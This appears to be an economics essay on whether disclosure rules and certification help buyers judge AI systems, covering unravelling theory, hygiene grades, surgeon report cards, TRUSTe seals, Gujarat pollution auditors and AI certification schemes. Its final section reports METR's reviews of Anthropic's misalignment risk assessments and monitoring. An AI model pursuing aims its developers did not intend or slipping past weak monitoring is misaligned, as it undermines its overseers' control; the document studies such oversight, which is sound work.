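A better survey would ask managers what error rate they expected before they adopted a system, how they had measured it, and what rate they found later. It would also need to include firms that kept their systems.

The well-known cases provide little evidence that vendors misled firms with claims the firms could not check. Commonwealth Bank overlooked its own call volumes. Klarna had measurements from millions of its own chats and, by its chief executive's account, paid too much attention to cost. Ford's executives blamed their own assumption about what AI could do with Ford's design requirements, and did not mention a vendor's promise. Klarna and Ford could miss a wrong answer or a weak design for some time, but so could everyone else, including whoever built the system.

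These are large companies with the data and staff to test what they buy, and their cases became well known partly because journalists and unions were watching them. An insurer with 2,000 claims a year has to rely far more on what its vendor tells it, and newspapers are unlikely to report it if the insurer goes back to using clerks.

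## Does making vendors disclose performance help?

Requiring vendors to publish their error rates could help small buyers that cannot afford to test a system themselves. Economists have argued that no law should be necessary, because good vendors would publish their rates anyway and buyers would suspect any vendor that didn't. This argument often fails in practice, and a legal duty to disclose removes only some of the reasons it fails.

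### Why silence should give bad vendors away

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published the argument in 1981. Suppose equal numbers of vendors sell claims software with undetected error rates of 1%, 2% and 3%. If each error costs the travel insurer $200 and a clerk costs $8 a claim, the systems are worth $6, $4 and $2 a claim as replacements for the clerk. Insurers who cannot tell the systems apart will pay the average of $4 a claim for any of them.

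A vendor with a 1% error rate can earn more by publishing it and charging $6. Once all such vendors do this, insurers know that a silent vendor has an error rate of 2% or 3%, and they offer it only $3. The vendors with a 2% rate then publish too, so they can charge $4. The vendors with a 3% rate have nothing to gain from publishing, but insurers can work out the rate from their silence. Economists call this unravelling. It would solve Akerlof's problem, since good vendors would get a good price and stay in the market.

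For this to happen, vendors must know their error rates, be able to publish them at no cost, and be unable to lie about them. Insurers must understand the figures and notice which vendors have not published theirs.

### Why vendors stay silent anyway

The same three kinds of vendor show what happens when one of these conditions fails.

| What goes wrong | Who gains by publishing a true rate | What a vendor with a 3% rate can charge |
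|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Vendors with 1% and 2% | $2.00 |
| Publishing costs $1.50 a claim | Vendors with 1% | $3.00 |
| Half of all vendors have never tested their systems | Tested vendors with 1% and 2% | $3.50 |
| Insurers assume that a silent vendor is average | Vendors with 1% | $4.00 |
| Nobody can check what vendors publish | Nobody | $4.00, or $6.00 if insurers believe a false claim |

A test on 600 claims costs $24,000, or $1.50 a claim for a vendor that handles 16,000 claims a year. With a 2% error rate, that vendor could charge $4 a claim if it published the result, but it would keep only $2.50 after paying for the test, so it prefers to stay silent and charge $3. A vendor with a million claims would pay about two cents a claim and could ignore the cost, unless its customers' claims differed so much that it needed a new test for each customer.

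A vendor's silence about its error rate is also harder to interpret when some vendors have never measured theirs. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that sellers with bad results can then stay silent, because buyers can't tell them apart from sellers with no results. This seems likely in AI, where a vendor may never have seen the kind of claim a customer handles.

Insurers that assume a vendor is average when it doesn't disclose its performance will overpay the worst vendors by $2 a claim. If the worst vendors' error rate were 5% instead of 3%, their systems would be worth less than nothing, and these insurers would still buy them.

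The last row of the table is close to how vendors advertise accuracy now. The insurer cannot check a figure such as "more than 99%", so a bad vendor can advertise the same figure as a good one, and a careful insurer will ignore such figures.

Buyers may also be unable to interpret a true figure. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure in Markets with Informed and Uninformed Customers* (Fishman and Hagerty, 2003) shows that sellers may not disclose voluntarily if too few customers would understand the disclosure. For example, a vendor with a 1% error rate might be able to charge an extra $2 a claim only to the insurers that understand its test report. If those insurers account for one claim in five, publishing the report brings in an average of 40 cents a claim, which may not cover the cost of the test. In Fishman and Hagerty's model, a law that forces the seller to disclose in this situation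 benefits the customers who understand, makes no difference to the others and harms the seller. The small insurers with the least expertise could therefore get nothing from such a law. Limited understanding has a similar effect in Zhang and colleagues' model of two competing vendors.

Sellers sometimes choose not to disclose information even when disclosure is free and everyone understands it. In *Strategic Information Disclosure*, Hotz and Xiao (2006) consider products with several features that customers value differently. Better information can make customers more willing to switch, which forces sellers to cut prices, so even the maker of a high-quality product may choose not to disclose.

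A legal duty to disclose can get reluctant vendors to pay for tests and reveal bad results, but it does not by itself make the published figures true or help buyers understand them. *How Enforcement Affects Disclosure* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) describes a model in which companies favor mandatory disclosure more when enforcement is strong. That makes sense for a good vendor, which gains little from publishing an honest error rate if its rivals can publish false ones without being punished.

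### Restaurant grades

Los Angeles County began grading restaurants on hygiene in January 1998, and restaurants displayed their grades on cards for customers to see. In a 2003 study, Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found that inspection scores rose by about 5%. A restaurant's revenue had not depended on its score before the cards, but afterwards restaurants with an A earned about 5% more. Jin and Leslie also found that 20% fewer people went to hospital with foodborne illnesses.

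The last result became a standard argument for disclosure. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide adopted restaurant grading after the study appeared, and that officials or commentators cited the fall in illness in 61% of the debates it identified. But when Ho and colleagues extended the hospital data from five years to 26, they found that the fall probably had another cause. Southern California had a very large salmonella outbreak a few years before grading began, and illness was already declining from its 1994 peak. The 2003 study compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, most of which the outbreak had affected less. When Ho and colleagues applied the same method to other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading, they found nearly identical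 apparent effects.

Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their result in a reply. They still found a decline in illness in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California, but conceded that it was not significant compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles grades might also have improved restaurants in neighbouring counties. This is possible, but the outbreak explains why illness fell across the whole region without assuming that restaurants in San Diego responded to grade cards in Los Angeles.

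Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so there is still some evidence that customers used the grades and that restaurants responded. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a later study with the review site Yelp, supports this. It found that when Yelp displayed San Francisco's hygiene scores, customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. A warning message on the worst restaurants' pages reduced these intentions by a further 9%, although it was based on the same scores. Restaurants with a warning also became less likely to get a second one.

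So disclosure can change what customers buy and how sellers pursue good grades without clearly improving the outcome that matters. A vendor required to publish its accuracy on a standard test will probably raise its score, but the insurer benefits only if the system also makes fewer mistakes on real claims.

### Report cards for heart surgeons

Surgeons can improve a published record by operating on healthier patients. In December 1990, New York began publishing hospitals' death rates after heart bypass surgery, and Pennsylvania followed in 1992 with figures for hospitals and individual surgeons. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon who examines a patient can see risks that the adjustment misses.

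*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) cites a survey in which 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery. Among cardiologists, who refer patients to surgeons, 59% said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients.

Earlier studies of New York had found large improvements in care, but most looked only at patients who had the operation. If surgeons turn away the sickest patients, the death rate among those they operate on will fall even if nobody operates any better. Dranove and colleagues avoided this problem by following all elderly patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme, who had a heart attack between 1987 and 1994. A heart attack is an emergency, so hospitals have little choice about whom they admit. The researchers compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania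 with those in other states.

After the report cards, heart attack patients in the two states became more likely to have bypass surgery, by between 0.6 and 0.9 percentage points from 13.1%. The whole increase was among healthier patients, who benefited slightly. Among patients who had been in hospital during the year before their heart attack, readmissions for heart failure rose by about two percentage points from 9.4%. Hospital spending rose for both groups. As intended, more of the severely ill patients went to teaching hospitals, which probably provide better care. But Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards made patients worse off overall, at least in the short run.

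Other researchers see more benefit. Kelham, Wragg and Jones (2019), in *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes*, write that systematic reviews mostly find that reporting improves patients' outcomes and may reduce deaths, though the underlying studies disagree widely. A review by Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026), *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, reports modest improvements in some outcomes but also a tendency to avoid high-risk patients. Hospitals may have learned to use the figures better since 1994, and states may have improved their adjustments.

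AI vendors can select their cases even more easily than surgeons can. Suppose 80% of claims are simple and 20% are complicated, and a system errs on 1% of the simple ones and 6% of the complicated ones. Its overall error rate is 2%. If the vendor sets the system to pass every complicated claim to a clerk, it can publish an error rate of 1% without improving the system. A rival vendor whose system handles every claim, and errs on 0.9% of the simple ones and 5.4% of the complicated ones, would have to publish 1.8%. Its system would look worse despite being more accurate on both kinds of claim.

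Passing difficult claims to a clerk may be a sensible way to use the system. But the insurer can compare the two vendors only if they also publish the share of claims their systems settle without a clerk. Preferably, they would publish the error rate for each type of claim too.

### An experiment with hidden lemons

Erlei and colleagues tested how much people gain from information about the AI systems on offer. Their 330 participants judged whether skin images showed cancer, whether to approve loans and whether hotel reviews were genuine, with ten decisions of each kind. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. They earned 30 coins, worth about ten cents, for each right answer.

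Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15%. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, depending on the group. A new set of ten appeared after each decision, so participants could not stick with a system that had worked.

Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw each system's accuracy on an outside test, which the researchers call partial disclosure. A low score always meant a lemon, but a third of the lemons scored high because of flaws in their data and then failed on the participant's task. A final group of 30 people, who faced nine lemons and one good system, saw both accuracy and data quality, so they could always identify the good system.

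With six lemons, partial disclosure should change a sensible person's decision. The researchers assumed that people would be right 55% of the time on their own, which earns 16.5 coins on average. A good system earns 27 coins and a lemon 4.5. Someone who picks a system at random can therefore expect

0.4 × 27 + 0.6 × 4.5 = 13.5 coins,

which is 3 less than they would earn alone. If they can see the accuracy scores, they will choose among the six systems with a high score. Four of these are good, so they can expect

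(4 × 27 + 2 × 4.5)/6 = 19.5 coins,

or 3 more than they would earn alone.

| Lemons among the ten systems | Expected gain from delegating, names only | Expected gain from delegating, accuracy shown | Measured benefit of showing accuracy, per ten decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +3.75 coins | +7.69 coins | 36 coins |
| 6 | −3 coins | +3 coins | 24 coins |
| 9 | −9.75 coins | −6.38 coins | 8 coins, not significant |

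The expected gains in this table follow from the paper's stated accuracy rates. The paper gives somewhat different values for three and nine lemons, which do not follow from those rates but point in the same direction.

An extra 36 coins means 1.2 more right answers per ten decisions, which is a large gain from a single imperfect number. Seeing the scores did not noticeably change how often participants delegated, but they chose better systems when they did.

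That was not enough when nine of the ten systems were lemons. Even the systems with high scores were then mostly lemons, so participants should have made every decision themselves, but they still delegated about a third of the time. A score helps a buyer choose between vendors, but the buyer also needs to know whether the best-looking one is good enough to use at all. The travel insurer can judge that by comparing the system's error rate with its limit of 3.75%, if it knows how often its own clerks make mistakes.

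Full disclosure raised earnings by 91 coins per ten decisions compared with seeing only names. But participants were reluctant to delegate more than 57.7% of decisions, which cost them an average of 147 coins over the whole experiment. They may have overrated their own judgment, wanted to stay in control or distrusted AI in general, but the study did not test these explanations.

The participants were ordinary people making small decisions, and a company with a purchasing department might do better. But in other ways the experiment was easier for buyers than a real market. Participants could trust that the scores were honest, and they knew what share of lemons had high scores. Vendors could not respond to the disclosure by choosing easier cases or training their systems for the test.

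### When the AI is worse than its users expect

*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which people also relied on bad AI advice when they did not know how bad it was. The 545 participants read five transcripts from a 1950s American television game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person, and tried to identify the one telling the truth in each.

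Participants then saw an AI's guesses and could switch to them. The researchers had collected these guesses from GPT-4, a 2023 model, and picked transcripts so that it was right about one, two or three of the five. Half of the participants learned how many it had got right, but not which ones.

| AI's accuracy | Switched to the AI's guess, accuracy hidden | Switched to the AI's guess, accuracy shown | Change in participants' accuracy, hidden | Change in participants' accuracy, shown |
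|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | −5 points | No clear change |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | No clear change | No clear change |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | +10 points | +10 points |

When participants did not know the AI's accuracy, they relied on all three versions about equally. On average, they expected the AI to be right about three of the five transcripts, whichever version they had. Disclosure therefore made little difference when the AI was right three times, but it protected people from the version that was right only once. Some still followed that version after learning its accuracy, although picking a contestant at random would have worked better.

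The participants treated an AI of unknown quality as a fairly good one, the mistake that lets bad vendors profit from not disclosing performance. However, the researchers, not a vendor, had withheld the AI's accuracy, so participants had no particular reason to be suspicious. Buyers might be warier of a vendor that refuses to answer a direct question.

The accuracy participants saw was also for exactly the five guesses they were about to use. A vendor cannot provide that figure, because it does not know how its system will handle the customer's next five claims. The scores in the study by Erlei and colleagues came from an outside test and are closer to what a vendor could publish.

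### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has the broadest disclosure rule of this kind. Article 13 applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many of those used for hiring, for credit scoring and for setting the price of life and health insurance. Vendors of such systems must give the organisations that use them, which the Act calls deployers, instructions that cover several of the things a buyer needs to know:

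- what the system is for
- how accurate it was in testing, by what measure, and what accuracy the deployer can expect
- which known or foreseeable circumstances could change that accuracy
- where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups of people
- how people should oversee it.

For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, vendors must also put these instructions in a public EU database, which could let buyers compare products before choosing. But Article 13 does not set a common measure of accuracy. One vendor of hiring software might report how often its system agrees with recruiters, while another might report how often the people it recommends are still in the job a year later. Both vendors could comply, but a buyer could not tell from these figures which system was better.

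Article 13 was due to apply to these systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for the listed uses to December 2027 at the latest, partly because the technical standards were not ready. The travel insurer would probably get no help from Article 13 in any case, because the Act lists pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance but not the settlement of claims for lost bags.

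### Predictive tools in American health records

American regulators have tried more detailed disclosure. Since January 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services has required companies that sell certified health-record software to describe the predictive tools they supply with it. Users must be able to look up 31 items, including the tool's intended use, uses to avoid, the data used to develop it, how the developer tested it and how well it performed.

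A developer may state that it has no information for certain items, such as performance on data from outside sources. Even this can be useful to a hospital. With a model like Epic's sepsis model, a hospital that found no outside results would at least have known what to ask. It would still have had to run its own test to learn how many of its patients the model missed.

A hospital's purchasing committee can study a list of 31 items, but a doctor with a patient waiting has little use for one. Erlei and colleagues argue that regulators should require a few figures that people can interpret, such as accuracy and where the data came from, rather than exhaustive technical detail. In their experiment, one figure helped a great deal, which supports requiring a few, but they didn't test whether a long document would have helped less.

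The American rule may not last. In December 2025 the department proposed dropping the requirement as part of a wider reduction in its health software rules.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 has been in force long enough to have a compliance record. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. Since July 2023, employers in the city that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion have had to commission an independent audit every year, publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Langley (2026), who works for a company that sells such audits, reports in *NYC Local Law 144* that penalties start at $500 for a first violation and rise to $1,500.

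The audits compare how often a tool selects people of different races and sexes. They do not measure reliability, so a tool that picked candidates at random could do well. The law also requires the employer that buys the tool, not the vendor, to publish. It is therefore a better test of whether companies obey disclosure rules than of whether buyers benefit from them.

In *Null Compliance*, student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The others were not necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that play a large enough part in the decision, and employers largely judge for themselves whether theirs do. An applicant who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer uses no such tool, has decided that its tool is exempt or is ignoring the law. Buyers face a similar problem when a vendor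 publishes no test results, because the vendor might never have tested its system.

The city did little to check whether companies complied. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city department that enforces the law. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the auditors examined 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the department had found one. The auditors called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that, among other problems, the department handled complaints inconsistently and started few inspections on its own initiative. The department has promised to adopt most of the auditors' recommendations.

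Better enforcement would produce more reports, but applicants would also need to know that the reports were accurate. PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* noted that the law had no way to verify what employers disclose. The auditors are supposed to be independent, but the employer pays them, and they may rely on data from the employer or vendor.

### What would make disclosure usable

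The most useful figure for the travel insurer would be the share of claims on which a system makes an undetected error, with "error" defined the same way for every vendor. Vendors should also have to disclose how many claims the system passed to people, because they could otherwise lower that share by having the system hand off difficult claims.

A single average is not enough, because buyers have different claims. Take the system that errs on 20% of claims with two separately booked flights, and suppose it errs on 1% of all others. At the travel insurer, such flights make up one claim in 20, so the overall error rate is

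0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.95%,

which is well below its limit of 3.75%. A competitor that specialises in cheap travel has them in 15% of its claims, and would face an error rate of

0.15 × 20% + 0.85 × 1% = 3.85%.

If clerks and errors cost both insurers the same, the first should buy the system and the second should not. A vendor that published only the 2% average would mislead the second insurer, even though the average is accurate. If the vendor published the two rates separately, each insurer could calculate its own figure from records it already has. But the vendor would need to know which types of claims have different error rates, and it might not discover that separately booked flights are a problem until a customer complains.

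Someone also has to check the figures, which can be inexpensive if buyers share the cost. An insurer with 2,000 claims a year will not pay $6,400 alone for a test that is worth at most $2,700 to it. Three such insurers with similar claims could split the cost, paying about $2,130 each, and all benefit. If 50 shared it, each would pay $128.

The claims in a shared test would have to stay secret and change regularly. Otherwise vendors could train their systems on them, and the published error rate would soon be a poor guide to how the systems would perform on next year's claims. Small insurers would also have to agree on who runs the test and trust that organisation with their customers' files.

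## When does certification help, and when does it mislead?

A certifier could run the shared test that small insurers need and publish results that a vendor could not make up. It might also discover error rates that the vendors did not know. But certifiers have their own interests, and a small insurer would find a certifier's work no easier to check than a vendor's. Zhang and colleagues leave out those interests by assuming certificates are always truthful.

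### Why a certifier may reveal very little

Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, studied a certifier that learns each product's quality and then chooses what to tell buyers. In a range of markets, a certifier without competitors does best by revealing only whether a product is above some minimal standard, and it can still take a large share of the gains from trade.

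Suppose four vendors can each handle one claim at no cost. Compared with a clerk, their systems are worth −$1, $1, $3 and $5 to an insurer. Without a certifier, insurers pay the average of $2 for any of them, and the total gain is $8. Now suppose a certifier passes every system that is better than a clerk. The three that pass are worth $3 on average, so insurers pay $3 for a certified system and nothing for an uncertified one. The certifier can therefore charge each of the three vendors almost $3. It collects nearly $9, although keeping the worst system out raised the total gain by only $1.

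If the certifier published what each system was worth, it would earn at most $6, by charging the two best vendors $3 each. It earns more by hiding the differences among the systems that pass. The extra earnings depend on insurers treating a missing certificate as a failure. If no vendor had a certificate, insurers would still pay $2 for an untested system, so a certificate would raise a vendor's price by only $1, and no vendor would pay almost $3 for it.

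Lizzeri shows that competition among certifiers can change the result and lead to full disclosure. For example, a second certifier could offer the best vendor a certificate showing its exact quality for $1. That vendor could then charge $5 and keep $4 instead of almost nothing. The remaining certified systems would be worth $2 on average, so the vendor whose system is worth $3 would want an exact certificate too.

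Certification doesn't always help. *Competition in Certification Markets* (Fazeli, 2019) presents a model of credit ratings in which one certifier sets a high standard and its rival sets the lowest possible one. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) finds that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose what information to provide, and that a higher pass mark would make the market more efficient.

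A certifier also has some reason to reveal more when vendors can improve their products, because a vendor will not pay to build a better system if a worse one gets the same seal. In Albano and Lizzeri's *Provision of Quality and Certification Intermediaries*, quality is costly to produce, and a monopoly certifier gives buyers noisy information about it.

A pass mark can mislead buyers even if the certifier is honest. The travel insurer needs an error rate below 3.75%, but a firm whose errors cost $1,000 each needs one below 1.55%. A certificate showing only that the rate is below 3.75% would be useful to the insurer but dangerous to the other firm, because the rate could still be above 1.55%.

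### A seal that attracted the wrong websites

In the early 2000s, many websites displayed seals to reassure visitors. The best-known came from TRUSTe, which certified sites' privacy practices and whose members included Microsoft and eBay. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) examined about half a million of the most visited websites to see whether those with seals deserved more trust.

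The data came from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. Its software entered a different email address in each sign-up form to see how much junk mail followed, and installed any programs the site offered to look for spyware. Edelman compared members of TRUSTe and of a smaller scheme, BBBOnLine, with other sites.

| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
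| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for traffic and the type of site. It also held, though less strongly, among sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which can fail the tests in more ways than simple pages. The journal version, *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications and Search Results* (2011), reports the same main result.

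A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's study, 0.17% of trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. Dishonest sites had a lot to gain from looking honest, and the seal was easy to get. TRUSTe relied mostly on applicants' descriptions of their own practices and charged them up to $7,999 a year. It had reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years. Between January 2003 and the study, it received 3,416 complaints and, by its own account, didn't require any member to change anything in response.

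TRUSTe's seal seems to have become less reliable over time. None of the 28 sites that TRUSTe had certified by January 1998 was untrustworthy, but 3.4% of the 1,554 it certified in January 2006 were. These figures are rough because Edelman had to judge the early members by their later behavior. They fit his explanation that reputable early members gave the seal a good reputation, which worse sites could use until visitors noticed.

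TRUSTe (2006) replied that about 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to make changes first. This doesn't explain why its members did worse than other sites. A better defence is that TRUSTe certified privacy practices, while SiteAdvisor looked for junk mail and spyware. A site could send hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. The seal may have been accurate about privacy practices and still have misled visitors who took it as a general sign of honesty. Edelman also had an interest to declare because he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

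BBBOnLine was stricter, requiring members to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, an American business association, and to have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. But three bad sites are too few to show that its members were better than average. Among sites with forms or downloads, Edelman's estimate suggests they were worse, though it is not statistically significant. The checks were also slow. BBBOnLine reported only 631 certificates and later closed the scheme to new applicants.

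### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that could cause serious pollution have had to submit an audit every year. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that changed this arrangement.

Under the old system, the low price of audits was an obvious warning sign. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but taking and analysing all the required samples at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so at least some auditors were evidently making up their readings. When independent engineers visited the same factories, they found that 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed pollution within the legal limit. Many of the reported figures were just below it.

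The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Independent engineers repeated 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

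Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Some firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement was not due to the researchers finding more honest auditors.

Factories in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and there was no clear change in air pollution. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because only the dirtiest factories cleaned up. They were the most likely to be punished after an honest report, and better audits might have achieved little without that enforcement. The regulator threatened to close factories or ordered their power cut off in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit,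 but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300, but they call these numbers far from definitive. They also warn that the engineers might start to collude with the auditors if the system ran for longer. The study funded the central pool, so the experiment does not show whether factories would have accepted a levy for it.

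### Who pays, who chooses and who rechecks

The researchers introduced all parts of the new system at once, so they could not measure what each part contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other. Auditors who earn more but face no checks can simply keep the money. Checks do little if a factory can still hire the most lenient auditor. Random assignment is not enough if the fee doesn't cover the work.

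The insurer can use a certifier's fee to help judge its certificate. Testing a system on 600 freshly graded claims costs $24,000. A certifier that charges $5,000 has probably either spread the cost over many vendors by reusing the same claims or graded fewer than 600.

Some evidence on whether it matters who pays for certification comes from finance, where companies usually pay for their own credit ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study of companies with two ratings, one from an agency paid by the companies it rates and one from an agency paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Insurers could pay for tests of claims software, as investors pay for ratings. But once the results were public, each insurer would prefer to let the others pay, so they would probably need a joint body with compulsory fees.

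Certifiers that depend on their clients can still be honest. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. A few large certifiers with well-known names to protect may also be more careful than dozens of small ones, though Duflo and colleagues point out that concentration did not keep reporting reliable in the United States without regulators.

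What the certifier examines also matters. In Gujarat, auditors and engineers measured the same pollutants at the same outlets, so it was clear when they disagreed. If a certifier only reviews a vendor's procedures, a second inspector has much less to compare. The certifier may correctly find that the vendor has a committee, a risk register and a policy on errors, even if the system gets 6% of claims wrong.

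### Certificates for AI systems

The best-known international scheme certifies an organisation's procedures for managing AI. It is based on ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in December 2023, which covers matters such as who is responsible for a system, how the organisation assesses its risks and how it responds to problems. A company that wants a certificate chooses and pays a certification body, which normally grants one for three years and visits every year. A companion standard from 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the certifiers, which accreditation bodies oversee.

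ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't set a maximum error rate. A vendor whose system makes errors on 6% of claims could earn a certificate if it managed that risk as the standard requires, while a more accurate vendor with poor records could fail. The certificate is still useful to the insurer because a vendor that tracks its errors can answer questions about them, but the insurer has to ask those questions.

The EU's AI Act requires a "conformity assessment" before a vendor can sell a high-risk system. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including hiring and credit scoring, vendors do the assessment themselves. They check their own quality management and technical documents, sign a declaration and add the CE mark. Authorities can inspect the system later and fine the vendor, but nobody outside the company has to look at it before the sale. A buyer who takes the CE mark on hiring software for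 an independent certificate is making a mistake like that of people who trusted a website because it had a TRUSTe seal.

Some systems need an outside inspector, which EU law calls a notified body. Vendors of biometric systems, such as face recognition, need one unless they have fully applied the official technical standards. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the procedure for that product, which often involves a notified body. Governments approve and supervise these bodies, but vendors choose and pay them.

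The Commission's proposed postponement also covers these assessments. They would start by December 2027 for the listed uses and by August 2028, a year later than planned, for AI in regulated products.

AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, comes closer to what the travel insurer needs. A start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company introduced it in 2025. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Auditors review a vendor's policies, and testers try to make the agent fail, for example by inventing an answer or misusing the software it controls. Certificates last a year, with new tests at least every quarter. The start-up also arranges insurance for certified agents, which may give it a reason to be strict. But the tests use general cases, so passing them does not show how often the agent would make mistakes on lost-bag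 claims.

Britain has focused on the people who do the checking. In a September 2025 roadmap, the government named the quality of assurance services, a shortage of skills and poor access to information about AI systems among the obstacles to a good market for third-party assurance. It planned to convene experts to write a code of ethics and describe the skills assurers need, which could later lead to professional certification. It also announced £11 million for new assurance methods. Better-trained assurers would make fewer honest mistakes, but training may not prevent dishonest reports, since the auditors in Gujarat already had to have relevant degrees.

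| Scheme | Who chooses and pays the checker | What the checker examines | Who oversees the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The certified company | Procedures | Accreditation bodies |
| EU self-assessment | No outside checker | The vendor reviews its own documents | Authorities can inspect after the sale |
| EU notified body | The vendor | Quality management and technical documents, with tests in some cases | National authorities |
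| AIUC-1 | The vendor | Policies and test results | The start-up behind the standard |
| Gujarat experiment | The researchers, from a central pool | Measured pollution | Engineers who repeated 20% of readings |

In all three outside checks for AI, the vendor chooses and pays the certifier, as in Gujarat before the experiment. These certifiers have more supervision than TRUSTe had, but accreditation bodies mostly check whether they follow the right procedures, so a lenient certifier with its records in order might still pass. Repeating a fifth of the tests on new claims would show whether the certifier's results were right.

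### What METR could confirm about Anthropic

Outside reviews of the companies that build leading models address a different question, whether a model could cause a catastrophe, but they show how much an independent expert can learn from inside a company. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that each of these companies give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

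METR, which ran the experiments with programmers, has done several of these reviews. In one, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment (an AI pursuing aims its developers did not intend). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

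The reviewers could check whether the evidence supported the conclusion and compare Anthropic's internal report with the public version. Examples missing from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. An ordinary reader could not have discovered this. But the reviewers worked only from the internal report, so they could not tell whether it left anything out. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it, but it did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

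METR has since gained more access. Six of its employees now have workspace at Anthropic and can use internal tools, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company can no longer veto their findings but can still require them to remove sensitive information.

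In November METR reviewed another part of the same report, on the risks of AI that automates research, this time with extensive private data from Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

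Readers cannot retrace most of the reasoning behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose that the removed evidence mattered to them. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained quite uncertain. Access let METR learn more than an outsider could, but it did not settle every question, and the public has to trust METR's judgment.

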